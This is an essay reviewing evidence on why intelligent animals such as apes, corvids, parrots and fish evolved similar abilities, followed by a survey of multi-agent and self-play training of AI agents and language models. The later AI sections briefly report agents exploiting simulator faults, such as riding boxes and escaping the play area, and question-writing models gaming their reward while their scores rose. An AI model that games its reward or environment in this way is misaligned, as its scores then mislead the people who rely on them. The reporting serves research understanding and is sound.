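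Dunbar's July 2026 paper, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, gives both social life and diet a role. It reports that brain growth in primates was associated with relying on large groups, rather than large bodies, as the main defence against predators. Brains grew substantially only in species that began eating more fruit. This fits the idea that group living drove brain growth and the energy supply limited it. That idea is hard to test against an ecological explanation, however, because a defender of the social hypothesis can classify any link with diet as a constraint. Evidence about which changes came first would help more. In Teja and colleagues' genetic study, changes in diet came before stronger selection on genes for brain size, and in birds, large brains seem to have evolved before lineages moved into variable climates.

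### Self-control as a direct test

Researchers can also avoid the problems with brain size by testing behaviour directly in many species. Evan MacLean and colleagues did this in their 2014 comparison of 36 species, which linked self-control to varied diets but not to group size. One of their two tasks was the transparent tube. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes the other, the A-not-B task. An animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. If it searched the old place, it had failed to hold back a habit.

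Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. The link with diet seemed to support foraging rather than social life as the source of an important ability, and this evidence did not depend on brain size alone.

Dunbar and Shultz object that self-control is useful in groups too. An animal that is still hungry must stop eating when its companions move on, or lose their protection. They combined the A-not-B scores with results from another test of self-control and ran a mediation analysis, a test of whether one variable affects another through a third. The data fitted a path from brain size to self-control to group size (p = 0.034), but not one from brain size to self-control to diet (p = 0.65).

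This reply has two weaknesses. The analysis assumes the direction of causation and cannot establish it. Dunbar and Shultz also measured diet by the percentage of fruit, whereas MacLean's team had found a link with the number of kinds of food. A monkey that eats almost nothing but figs scores high on fruit percentage but low on the number of foods.

Researchers also dispute whether the results apply beyond primates. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the A-not-B task. Performance was related to brain size in monkeys and apes but not in other mammals. But this part of the comparison included only three bird species and one rodent, far too few to show that birds or rodents lack self-control.

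*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these corvids match great apes at holding back an unproductive movement, despite their much smaller brains. Absolute brain size therefore predicts self-control poorly across distant lineages, as one would expect if the number and arrangement of neurons matter more than brain volume.

The tests may also measure only a simple form of self-control. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes stopping a useless movement from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Great apes, corvids and parrots all do well at waiting for a larger reward, which is closer to the planning in the shared cognitive profile than reaching around a transparent tube is. MacLean's study is still the broadest direct comparison here, but it supports only a link between varied diets and one simple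 skill, mainly in primates.

### Energy budgets and human brain growth

Mauricio González-Forero used mathematical models rather than correlations among living species. He modeled how natural selection would divide an animal's energy to investigate which conditions would produce a human brain.

In the model Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published in 2018, an individual divides its energy at every age among its brain, its reproductive tissue and the rest of its body. A larger brain brings more skill, and skill brings in more energy, but brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run. How much energy a given level of skill brings in depends on the challenge. An individual may face nature alone, face it with partners, compete with another individual, or join its group in competing with another group. They varied the mix of these challenges to see which mixes produced adult brain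 and body sizes like those of modern humans.

The model best matched human brain size with 60% ecological challenges faced alone, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals. These figures describe the challenges an individual meets, not the share of brain growth each one causes. Cooperation tended to reduce brain size, because an individual could rely on its partner's skill and put less energy into its own brain. This result is hard to reconcile with the Machiavellian version of the social hypothesis, which makes rivalry within groups the main pressure. But a model can match human brain size for the wrong reasons, and this one depends on its assumptions about how skill turns into energy.

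A later version of the model changes how to interpret the match. It tracks how the division of energy changes over generations as well as within a life. As Leadbeater and Thornton describe, González-Forero and Aida Gómez-Robles used it to simulate six lines of human ancestors and relatives. In the simulation, brains grew as a by-product of selection for fertility.

A standard equation for traits that vary together shows how this can happen:

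change in brain size = (V × selection on brain size) + (C × selection on fertility)

V is the heritable variation in brain size, and C measures how much the inherited differences that raise fertility also enlarge the brain. Suppose larger brains give no advantage, so the first term is zero. If C is positive and selection favours fertility, average brain size still increases each generation. A biologist who saw only the larger brains might conclude that selection had favoured intelligence.

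In the later model, development links fertility to brain size only in challenging environments. A correlation between hard conditions and large brains could therefore be causal without any selection for solving the problems those conditions pose. The main gap is that the researchers cannot yet explain why development ties fertility so closely to brain size. The model also concerns the human lineage, and nobody has shown that it applies to crows or dolphins.

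### Selection within living populations

If selection favours cognitive ability, biologists should sometimes be able to observe it. The magpie and chickadee studies looked for it, but about 70% of such studies find no effect, according to a 2025 review by Joah Madden and colleagues.

Leadbeater and Thornton list several reasons why selection might go undetected. An animal may score low because it was not hungry that day. A good memory may weaken another useful trait, cancelling out the benefit. Samples are often small, and some researchers present patterns they noticed only after collecting the data as firm conclusions, which can also create false positives.

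In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues estimated how serious such problems are across the field. They reanalysed data from 28 published papers that had pooled studies of learning, memory and decision-making in animals. For each topic, they took the pooled average as the true effect, then corrected it where small or early studies had reported unusually large effects, a sign that weaker results had gone unpublished. They then calculated each study's statistical power, the probability that it would detect an effect of that size.

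| Average for individual studies | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical power | 17% | 9% |
| Exaggeration of effects that reach significance | 2.9 times | 7.8 times |
| Significant effects in the wrong direction | 2.7% | 9.9% |

Low statistical power exaggerates effects because a small study can reach significance only when chance makes the effect look unusually large. Researchers often make this worse by excluding animals that fail to complete a task, which removes poor performers and shrinks the sample. Average power was low in ecology and evolution, at 23% before correction and 15% after, and even lower in animal cognition.

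Pooling studies helps, but pooled results can still be unreliable. Of 48 pooled averages, 31 were significant at first, and 18 of those lost significance after correction for publication bias. This is a reason for caution about any pooled result, including the support that Speechley and colleagues found for the social intelligence hypothesis across 103 studies. The correction may go too far in some cases, because small studies can report larger effects for other reasons, such as testing different species.

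If selection acted on cognition in every population, and studies had 17% power, about 83% of them would still find nothing, so the figure of 70% in Madden's review is weak evidence that selection is absent. It is not evidence that selection is common either, because researchers who find an effect are more likely to publish it. The studies in the review may also have had more or less power than the average for the field.

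The finding that cleverer female magpies raised more young came from 22 birds, so the true effect could easily be smaller than reported. The chickadee result is more secure because it came from 227 birds and fits separate evidence that spatial memory is heritable, but it concerns only that one narrow skill.

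## Whether shared pressures explain shared abilities

Biologists have not settled which pressure enlarged brains, but many think that similar ways of life produced similar minds. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, for example, attributes the comparable performance of these groups on many tasks to social and ecological pressures. Anyone who also wants to predict where intelligence will be absent needs a further step, so the full argument is:

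1. Apes, corvids, parrots, dolphins and, in some respects, octopuses share a cognitive profile.
2. Their ancestors faced similar selection pressures.
3. Those pressures caused the profile.
4. Therefore, without those pressures, we should not expect the profile.

There is some evidence for each of the three premises, but the conclusion would not follow even if all of them were true.

### The same tests for different species

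Most evidence for a shared profile comes from experiments designed for one species at a time. A test battery, which gives several species the same set of tasks, allows a more direct comparison. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues devised the Primate Cognition Test Battery to compare young children with chimpanzees and orangutans. In the physical tasks, subjects follow food hidden under a moving cup, choose the larger of two amounts, or tell from a rattle which cup is full. In the social tasks, they use a person's pointing, follow her gaze, or copy a solution.

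In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which chose by pecking or pointing with their beaks. The team tested them at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, although one bird dropped out. Scores hardly changed with age. The table gives approximate success rates converted from the team's statistical model estimates, using only tasks where the success rate from guessing is known. The ape data come from Herrmann's study.

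| Kind of task | Guessing | Ravens | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 33% | 32% | 68% | 54% |
| Quantities | 50% | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Causality | 50% | 55% | 64% | 61% |
| Communication | 50% | 54% | 66% | 66% |
| Theory of mind | 50% | 53% | 58% | 55% |

The ravens scored fairly close to the apes on all but the spatial tasks, partly because the apes themselves did not score far above chance. In the theory-of-mind task in the table, the animals had to choose the cup that a person was trying to open or reach. All three species did little better than chance, so their similar scores are weak evidence that they share the ability.

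The battery also distinguishes poorly between primates. Pika and colleagues cite a study in which baboons and long-tailed macaques scored about as well as the apes on most tasks. A raven that matches a chimpanzee on these tests may therefore match a baboon too. The battery does detect some differences, since two-year-old children clearly outperformed both apes on the social tasks.

Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues (2019), in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, gave 37 parrots from four species a similar set of 15 tests. The parrots performed at chance throughout, although the same species had done well in earlier experiments. Yet they did significantly worse than the primates on only one group of tasks. Lambert, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *Birds of a feather?*, question whether parrots and corvids are as similar as their shared nickname, "feathered apes", implies.

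The difference between the ravens and the parrots may have more to do with the people testing them. The two experimenters who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, while the parrots worked with people who had not raised them, including some strangers. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reviews evidence that such details affect apes too. Orangutans that paid more attention to humans solved problems better, and chimpanzees made better use of an experimenter's cues when she competed with them for food. Pika's team tentatively suggest that the ravens had poor spatial scores because they also treated the experimenter as a competitor. Wild ravens hide food and steal it from one another, so they are probably better at finding hidden food than the scores in the table indicate.

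*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* recommends comparing the mistakes animals make, which can be more informative than comparing their total scores. A good example is working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while an animal uses it. In *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, Balakhonov and Rose (2017) adapted a monkey experiment for two carrion crows and estimated that the crows could hold about four items, much like monkeys.

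Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021), in *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, used the same task. The crows saw coloured squares and, after a short delay, had to indicate which one had changed colour. They were right about 96% of the time with one square on the side where the change occurred, 78% with two and 58% with three. With only one square on that side, adding squares on the other side made little difference. Monkeys show much the same pattern. This is better evidence of similarity than a matching total score, because the two species also fail in the same way.

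### Abilities and bodies

Barton and Barrett have a more basic objection to the idea of a shared profile. They argue that psychologists devised the categories of planning, reasoning and self-control for humans, and that researchers then looked for them in other species. People also treat apes as the standard, asking whether crows are "feathered apes" but never how apes measure up to crows.

They also deny that such abilities can be separated from an animal's senses and movements. Human babies who fail the A-not-B task, in which they must stop searching an object's old hiding place, can pass it if an experimenter adds weights to their arms or stands them up. These changes should not matter if the task measured only a baby's idea of the hidden object. In another experiment, three primate species watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and how well they predicted the outcome depended on how opposable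 their own thumbs were.

On this view, octopuses are a poor example of ape-like intelligence in a different body. Most of their neurons are in their arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring. Octopuses and chimpanzees can both open containers, but the processes that guide an octopus's arm and a chimpanzee's hand may have little in common.

The best reply comes from the crows' working memory. While the birds did the task, Hahn's team recorded 362 neurons in a forebrain area that does similar work to the primate prefrontal cortex but has a different structure. As squares were added on one side, the neurons carried less information about each colour. The team explained this by divisive normalisation, in which the activity of a whole group of neurons scales down each neuron's response. In simplified form,

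response to one item = its signal ÷ (constant + sum of the signals from all items)

If each signal is 10 and the constant is 2, the response to an item is 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 when it is alone, 0.45 when there are two items and 0.31 when there are three. Each extra item weakens the response to the others, and the largest drop is from one item to two, as it was in the recordings. The same computation fits data from monkeys. Differently built brains therefore seem to reach the same limit in the same way, which suggests that "working memory" describes a process they share.

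This reply supports at most part of the profile, because its evidence concerns working memory rather than planning or causal reasoning, and macaques rather than apes. Normalisation also occurs in many animals, including in their sensory systems, so it may have arisen in crows without any special pressure. The separate limits for the two sides of the visual field fit Barton and Barrett's view that cognition depends on the senses.

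Barton and Barrett accept that distantly related lineages can evolve similar behaviour and face similar problems, such as putting actions in the right order to get food. We can therefore keep a modest version of the first premise, that these animals solve some of the same problems flexibly, but we should not assume that they use the same mental processes.

### Similar problems and different ways of life

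These lineages faced similar pressures only in a loose sense. Orangutans spend much of their time alone, most octopuses are solitary, dolphins have no hands, and many parrots live in steady climates. Each lineage fits some of the proposed pressures, but no single pressure fits them all well. The list of pressures is also long enough that almost any animal would fit at least one.

This problem is worse because biologists picked these lineages for seeming intelligent, and then looked for what their ways of life had in common. A fair test also needs animals that face the same pressures but lack the profile, and there are many. Woodpeckers in stable, cooperative groups have relatively small brains, and coatis find fruit trees about as efficiently as spider monkeys do.

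An animal's present way of life can also mislead us about what selected for its intelligence. Osvath and colleagues point out that New Caledonian crows dig out grubs with tools rather than with specialised beaks. In their account, the crows then evolved a straight bill and an unusually wide field of binocular vision because of this habit. The crows may have started using tools because they were already clever, and so created the selection pressure that now appears to explain their intelligence.

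Comparisons between close relatives provide better evidence that pressures shape cognition. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* describes laboratory tests of North American corvids. Clark's nutcrackers, which depend heavily on stored food, usually do better than other corvids on spatial tasks, while the highly social pinyon jays do better on tasks that resemble social problems. These results support the third premise for particular abilities, but they do not explain the broad profile, because each pressure seems to have improved the particular skill it required.

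### Inherited brains and bodies

Selection pressures can act only on what a lineage already has. Insect wings and bird wings evolved from different structures, but birds and bats both evolved wings from forelimbs inherited from a wingless common ancestor. This is parallel evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits by modifying the same inherited structures. To explain why birds and bats both fly, we need to know about those forelimbs as well as the advantages of flight.

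Osvath and colleagues think much of the similarity between bird and mammal intelligence arose this way. Both groups inherited a hippocampus, a cerebellum and basal ganglia (structures involved in controlling movement). A region of the bird forebrain also receives information from sight, hearing and touch by much the same route as the mammalian neocortex. In 2014 there was good evidence that the common ancestor of birds and mammals had simple forms of the cells and circuits behind this.

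Newer evidence weakens part of that case. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) reports the comparison of chicken, mouse and gecko embryos in which similar circuits formed in different ways. It also reports that most of the neurons that excite other neurons had diversified. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved these sensory circuits more independently than Osvath's team believed. The finding does not apply to the hippocampus or the cerebellum, which both groups inherited.

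Parallel evolution makes the lineages less independent as tests of the pressures. Suppose a pressure produces the profile half the time in lineages with a suitable brain, and never in others. Several successes among the suitable lineages would make the pressure look powerful, but they would not show how rarely such a brain evolves. Apes and dolphins both inherited a mammalian brain, and corvids and parrots a bird brain, so these four lineages are closer to two independent cases than to four, with octopuses as a possible third.

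Osvath and colleagues suggest studying how young animals acquire a skill. If two species go through the same stages, the skill may have evolved in parallel, and if the stages differ, it probably has separate origins. Pika and colleagues cite a comparison of two bird and eleven mammal species in which ravens developed faster than the others but in a broadly similar order. This fits parallel evolution, but the order may come from the tasks. An animal that cannot yet find an object it saw someone hide is unlikely to find one that someone moved while it was hidden.

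Inherited bodies also matter because they determine what animals can try. A raven could not crack nuts with a chimpanzee's stone, and might not be able to lift it. Coombs and Trestman (2024), in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, compared 35 traits across 17 major animal lineages. They attribute the complex brains and cognition of vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods to a combination of traits that includes sharp eyes and fast, agile movement. These traits may be necessary for complex cognition, but they are not enough. Pigeons also see well and fly, but they are worse than crows at applying what they learn to new problems.

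Selection on the nervous system itself may be another cause. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) argue that selection for efficient or robust nervous systems can change how they process information, and so which abilities can evolve later. An ability might then appear partly because of a change that selection favoured for another reason.

### What fish can do with small brains

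Most of the evidence on the proposed pressures concerns brain size, so it supports the third premise only if whatever causes large brains also causes the profile. Fish are a good test of this. A typical bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of a fish, amphibian or reptile of the same body size, so fish should lack most of the profile if it required a large brain.

Triki, van Schaik and Bshary's *The Fish Challenge to Vertebrate Cognitive Evolution* lists many abilities that experiments have found in one fish species or another. Fish can learn from each other, compare quantities and hold back a useless movement. Cleaner wrasse can infer that A beats C from the fact that A beats B and B beats C, and they pass a version of the mirror test. Groupers, large reef fish, recruit moray eels to hunt with them and prefer eels that are good partners. Chimpanzees make a similar choice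 when they need help to pull in food with a rope.

Fish do worse when a task requires more memory. When an experimenter hides an object behind one of two barriers, the fish tested so far score between 50% (chance) and 75%, while primates, dolphins and birds score up to 90%. In another test, animals learned one pair of coloured shapes after another and then had to recall the earlier pairs. Trout and sticklebacks remembered up to five pairs, and chickens, mice and rats up to eight. One elephant remembered all 22 it was given. The best bees remembered four, almost as many as the fish, though their brains are far smaller.

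Triki and colleagues suggest that most of the extra tissue in bird and mammal brains handles the senses and movement. Even in clear water, an animal can see only about 10 to 30 metres, while on land it may benefit from spotting a predator kilometres away. Animals on land also have to support their weight and avoid tripping, or steer through branches in flight. Elephant fishes support this explanation. They find prey by sensing electric fields, and their brains are about as large relative to their bodies as those of average birds and mammals, mainly because of an enormous cerebellum.

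A selection pressure can therefore enlarge a brain without producing the shared profile of abilities, and some of those abilities can evolve without a large brain. This makes brain size weaker evidence of intelligence.

The evidence from fish also makes the first premise less distinctive, because abilities that many small-brained animals share cannot set apes and crows apart. A defender could reply that a single ape or crow combines many abilities and applies them to new problems. In the few fish species tested for such a general ability, individuals that do well on one task do not reliably do well on others. But Schubiger and colleagues report that the evidence for a general ability is also mixed among primates. Barton and Barrett agree with Triki's team that the senses and movement explain much of brain size. They reject the further claim that fish and mammals have similar amounts of cognition,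 because they do not think anyone can measure cognition apart from the senses and movement.

### Other causes of the same abilities

Even if shared pressures did cause this profile of abilities, they could be sufficient for it without being necessary, just as lightning can start a forest fire but forests can also burn without it. To show that the pressures are necessary, we would need evidence that nothing else can produce the same abilities.

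The animals are evidence that no single pressure is necessary. If social life helped produce the profile in dolphins and difficult food helped produce part of it in octopuses, neither pressure was necessary in both. A weaker conclusion is reasonable for animals, that a large brain must bring some benefit that makes up for the energy it uses. We cannot infer from this what the benefit must be, and the conclusion may not apply at all to AI, which did not evolve under the same constraints.

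If different pressures led to similar abilities, they may have worked through a more general condition, that acquiring information pays. We can measure the benefit as

value of information = average payoff with it − average payoff without it

Suppose food worth 10 units is in one of two places, with equal chances. An animal that knows which place is right gets 10, and one that guesses gets 5 on average, so the information is worth 5 each time. It is worth nothing if the animal cannot reach either place, or if the food is always in the same place, because an inherited habit would then do just as well. The same calculation applies to choosing between two possible allies or two tools. Selection favours the ability to acquire such information when the information's total value over a lifetime outweighs the burden of the necessary brain tissue.

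This would explain why no single pressure accounts for intelligence in every lineage, since rivals, scattered fruit, enclosed food and skilled companions can all make information valuable. Inherited structures would also matter, because an animal needs senses to acquire information and a body that can act on it. *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* (2025) supports the idea that the benefit is widespread, because animals may gain from past experience in many tasks, such as learning which nest-building methods work.

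The condition is too broad to explain the profile by itself, because almost every animal benefits to some extent from information. Chickadees benefit greatly from remembering where their seeds are, but this does not seem to have made them more flexible. General abilities should be more likely to evolve where many kinds of information are useful and an animal cannot inherit a separate solution for each. The successful predictions about cephalopods offer some support for this, since the model behind them allows any useful knowledge to favour a larger brain. But those predictions were about brain size, and the fish are a reason to test this idea by measuring the abilities themselves.

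## Recreating social pressure in AI with many learning agents

Computer scientists can train some programs alone and others together, then compare the results. This is roughly like rerunning the evolution of crows without their rivals, which nobody can do. They call these programs agents and train them mostly by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards.

### How learners create problems for each other

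*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) starts from a one-player version of the board game Go. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player that has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns this into Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

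The opponent makes such a difference because it learns too. Suppose that in Go, Black starts by building a wall along the edge, and White learns to put stones in the way. Black then learns to capture White's isolated stones by surrounding them. White learns to keep its stones connected, and Black needs a new plan. Leibo and his co-authors call this an autocurriculum, a sequence of new challenges that agents create for one another as they learn.

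Without an autocurriculum, researchers have to design the challenges themselves, which is slow. An autocurriculum also tends to keep the difficulty about right, since the opponents improve together, and it reduces the need for deliberate experimentation. An agent that always takes the best action it knows can easily get stuck, but if its opponents keep making that action less effective, it ends up trying new ones.

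Cooperation can also create new challenges. If agents share a pasture, each may gain by overgrazing it. Punishing offenders can solve this, but then each member would prefer that others do the punishing. Leibo and colleagues connect the competitive kind of autocurriculum to Humphrey's argument about social intelligence. The main difference is that their agents adapt by learning, whereas in Humphrey's argument, as in the evolved cooperation networks of McNally and colleagues, the change happens over generations.

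### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known demonstration, a game of hide-and-seek run at OpenAI. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%.

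After that, every hider received +1 at each step when all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but they received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
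| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. In a separate measurement, their standard model took 34 hours of training to reach that stage. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they were not on the ground.

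This sequence resembles an arms race, because each strategy became useful only after the other side had adopted the one before it. But the designers supplied the ramps, the movable boxes, the locks and the hiders' head start. They also built in cooperation by giving teammates identical rewards. The network's size stayed fixed at 1.6 million weights, and the agents faced no penalty for using them, so the experiment shows how rivals can drive learning but not how they could enlarge a brain that needs a lot of energy.

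The team also compared competition with artificial curiosity, which rewards a lone agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Curious agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward counted only new box positions, but much less when it counted everything they could observe. Competition made the boxes useful to the agents, so the team did not have to single them out in the reward.

To test whether the skills were useful elsewhere, Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks. They compared them with agents first trained with a curiosity reward and with agents that started from scratch.

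| Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Keep count of boxes that move behind a wall | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

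The last result is surprising because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. The researchers suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving their world, but that their skills were too closely tied to the original game to adapt easily. The agents' behaviour in hide-and-seek was impressive, but it is weak evidence that competition produces general ability.

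### Where the loop stalls

An autocurriculum can repeat itself, with agents continuing to adapt but learning nothing new. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent facing an opponent that always plays rock learns to play paper. The opponent then switches to scissors, the agent to rock, the opponent to paper and the agent to scissors, which brings the opponent back to rock. The same can happen in more complicated games if agents forget how to beat strategies they no longer meet.

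One remedy is to train against many past opponents as well as the latest one. If these play rock, paper and scissors equally often, the average payoff of any move is

(1 + 0 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0

No move is then better than any other, so the agent has no reason to keep switching. This ends the cycle, but in such a small game it also ends the learning. Go and chess have so many possible strategies that agents can keep finding new ones for much longer. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, rediscovered standard sequences of moves known to human experts and later dropped some of them for new variations.

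Even so, competition between two players may stop producing new strategies. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) reports that as players in such games become more skilled, the useful strategies shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle. Hide-and-seek's designers also thought its agents were unlikely to get beyond the sixth strategy in that world.

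Agents may also improve by exploiting faults in the simulator instead of developing a useful skill. Some hiders learned to escape from the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. Such a fault can keep an arms race going, as box riding did, but what the agents learn from it may be useless elsewhere.

Agents develop more strategies in varied environments, and training with varied partners may also help. When Baker's team randomised the environment less, fewer of the strategies appeared, and some hiders ran around using boxes as portable shields. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) reviews DeepMind experiments in which agents differed in how much they valued other agents' rewards. Agents from mixed populations learned strategies that worked in a wider range of situations than those learned in uniform populations.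 In a cooperative cooking game, an agent trained with many different partners also worked well with unfamiliar people, although it had learned without human data.

In another approach, called "Malthusian" reinforcement learning, groups of agents that do well grow larger, so their members face more competition for limited resources. A strategy that worked in a small group may then stop working, which pushes the agents to find another.

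### Rewards for helping relatives

Most of these experiments divide agents into teammates and opponents, while animals often have companions whose interests only partly match their own. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tried to reproduce this by giving each agent a set of artificial genes. An agent's reward was

own payoff + h × the other agent's payoff

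where h is the share of genes the two have in common. The idea comes from inclusive fitness in biology, which counts an animal's effect on relatives that carry the same genes as well as on its own offspring.

Suppose helping takes 1 unit from an agent and gives another agent 3. If they share three quarters of their genes, helping changes the first agent's reward by 0.75 × 3 − 1 = +1.25, so it should help. If they share only a quarter, the change is −0.25 and it should refuse. In general, an agent should help when the fraction of shared genes, h, times the other agent's gain exceeds its own loss. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule.

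In a test of this, 64 agents played a prisoner's dilemma with one another and could learn a separate response to each opponent. They learned to cooperate under roughly the conditions the rule predicts. The result confirms that simple learners can find the best response to the new reward, but the rule follows directly from how the reward is defined.

Rosseau and colleagues did not test for gains outside the game. They propose moving to a larger simulated world where agents gather food, fight and reproduce. An agent there might have two close relatives who are barely related to each other, and learn to make peace between them or to side with one. It is still only a hypothesis that such rewards lead to an autocurriculum, let alone to general intelligence.

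### Language models that play against themselves

Researchers have also tried self-play with language models, which have already learned a great deal from text before their first game. An early attempt, in 2024, used a simple word game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game against copies of themselves, with rewards based only on the game's result. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science.

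| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

These skills transferred much further than those from hide-and-seek. But the large gains were in the first three models, which had not yet had the usual training to follow instructions or reason. The other two models had already had such training, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have drawn out abilities that the base models had already learned from text, and other kinds of training can do that too.

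The opponent's ability to adapt did matter. When a model trained against a fixed opponent (one of Google's Gemini models), its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had learned to exploit that opponent's habits. In self-play, each version of the model won only slightly more than half its games against a recent predecessor, so the games stayed challenging.

The training was fragile, though. In many games one seat has an advantage, so a win there says less about how well the model played. Liu and colleagues corrected for this with

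credit = result − average result for that seat in that game

Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The first player then averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. Subtracting these averages gives the first player a reward of 0.6 for a win and the second player 1.4. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%.

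*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a cooperative card game to the competitive ones. The trained model improved by up to 28.7% on games it had not trained on. On reasoning benchmarks, its average rose from 60.74% to 62.79% when it worked alone, and it gained 3.5 points on average as part of existing multi-agent systems. The largest gain in those systems was 10 points on a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, which amounts to three more correct answers. A model trained with SPIRAL, which uses only competition, averaged slightly higher when working alone, at 63.75%, so adding cooperation seems to have helped mainly with working in groups.

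A more recent experiment separates playing from copying. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, used a language model to write 26 new games, checked them automatically and expanded them into hundreds of variants. A large "teacher" model played these games against itself. Smaller models first learned to imitate its play and written reasoning, and then improved by self-play. These are the averages over 13 reasoning benchmarks for one of the smaller models:

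| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.5% |
| Imitating the teacher's moves without its reasoning | 28.8% |
| Imitating the teacher on problems that are not games | 60.8% |
| Imitating the teacher on the new games | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Self-play added only 2.4 points for this model and between 0.3 and 2.8 for the other three. Imitating the teacher's reasoning on ordinary problems helped almost as much as imitating its reasoning about games, and for one of the four models it helped more. The imitation stage was closer to learning from a skilled companion than to outwitting a rival, and it was not an autocurriculum because the teacher did not adapt to its students.

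Variety also helped here, with the average rising from 59.1% to 63.5% when the number of game types increased from 4 to 23 and the number of recorded games stayed fixed. *Stratagem* (2026) suggests that a few games may not be enough because a model can learn facts that are useful only in those games, such as that a king beats a queen in cards. It proposes giving extra credit to reasoning that would also make sense outside the game.

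Instead of games, other researchers have one model write questions for another to solve. Progress often stalls after early gains. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) attributes this to the lack of anything that limits questions in ordinary language the way the rules of Go fix the legal moves and the winner. The question writer can settle into a narrow range of questions without this showing up in the usual measures of variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. A system may demand variety within each round but repeat the same kinds of question across rounds, or it may count differently worded questions as new when they require the same skill.

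The question writer can also exploit its reward, much as the hide-and-seek agents exploited their simulator. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to this exploitation. It also cites a case in which a model's scores rose while its answers became less varied and it got worse at unfamiliar problems. A higher average score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more flexible model.

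Training different models together may help avoid such traps. *Co-RL* (2026) trained three models from different families together, rewarding each for matching another's majority answer. All five base models tested in such groups improved, and each did at least as well as when rewarded for correct answers. But agreeing with a peer is a much simpler social task than competing with one.

### Training teams of agents

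Language models can also train as teams. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) set up small simulated companies in which one agent acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists. The agents communicated through a message board and shared files. They all used the same model, and each received credit for the whole team's result.

Training raised the average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, a team with up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all of them. On a set of difficult mathematical proofs, the team scored 39.0% and the single agent 23.8%. Agents also reviewed each other's work in 67% of runs after training, up from 40% before, and more of them took on leading roles in software projects.

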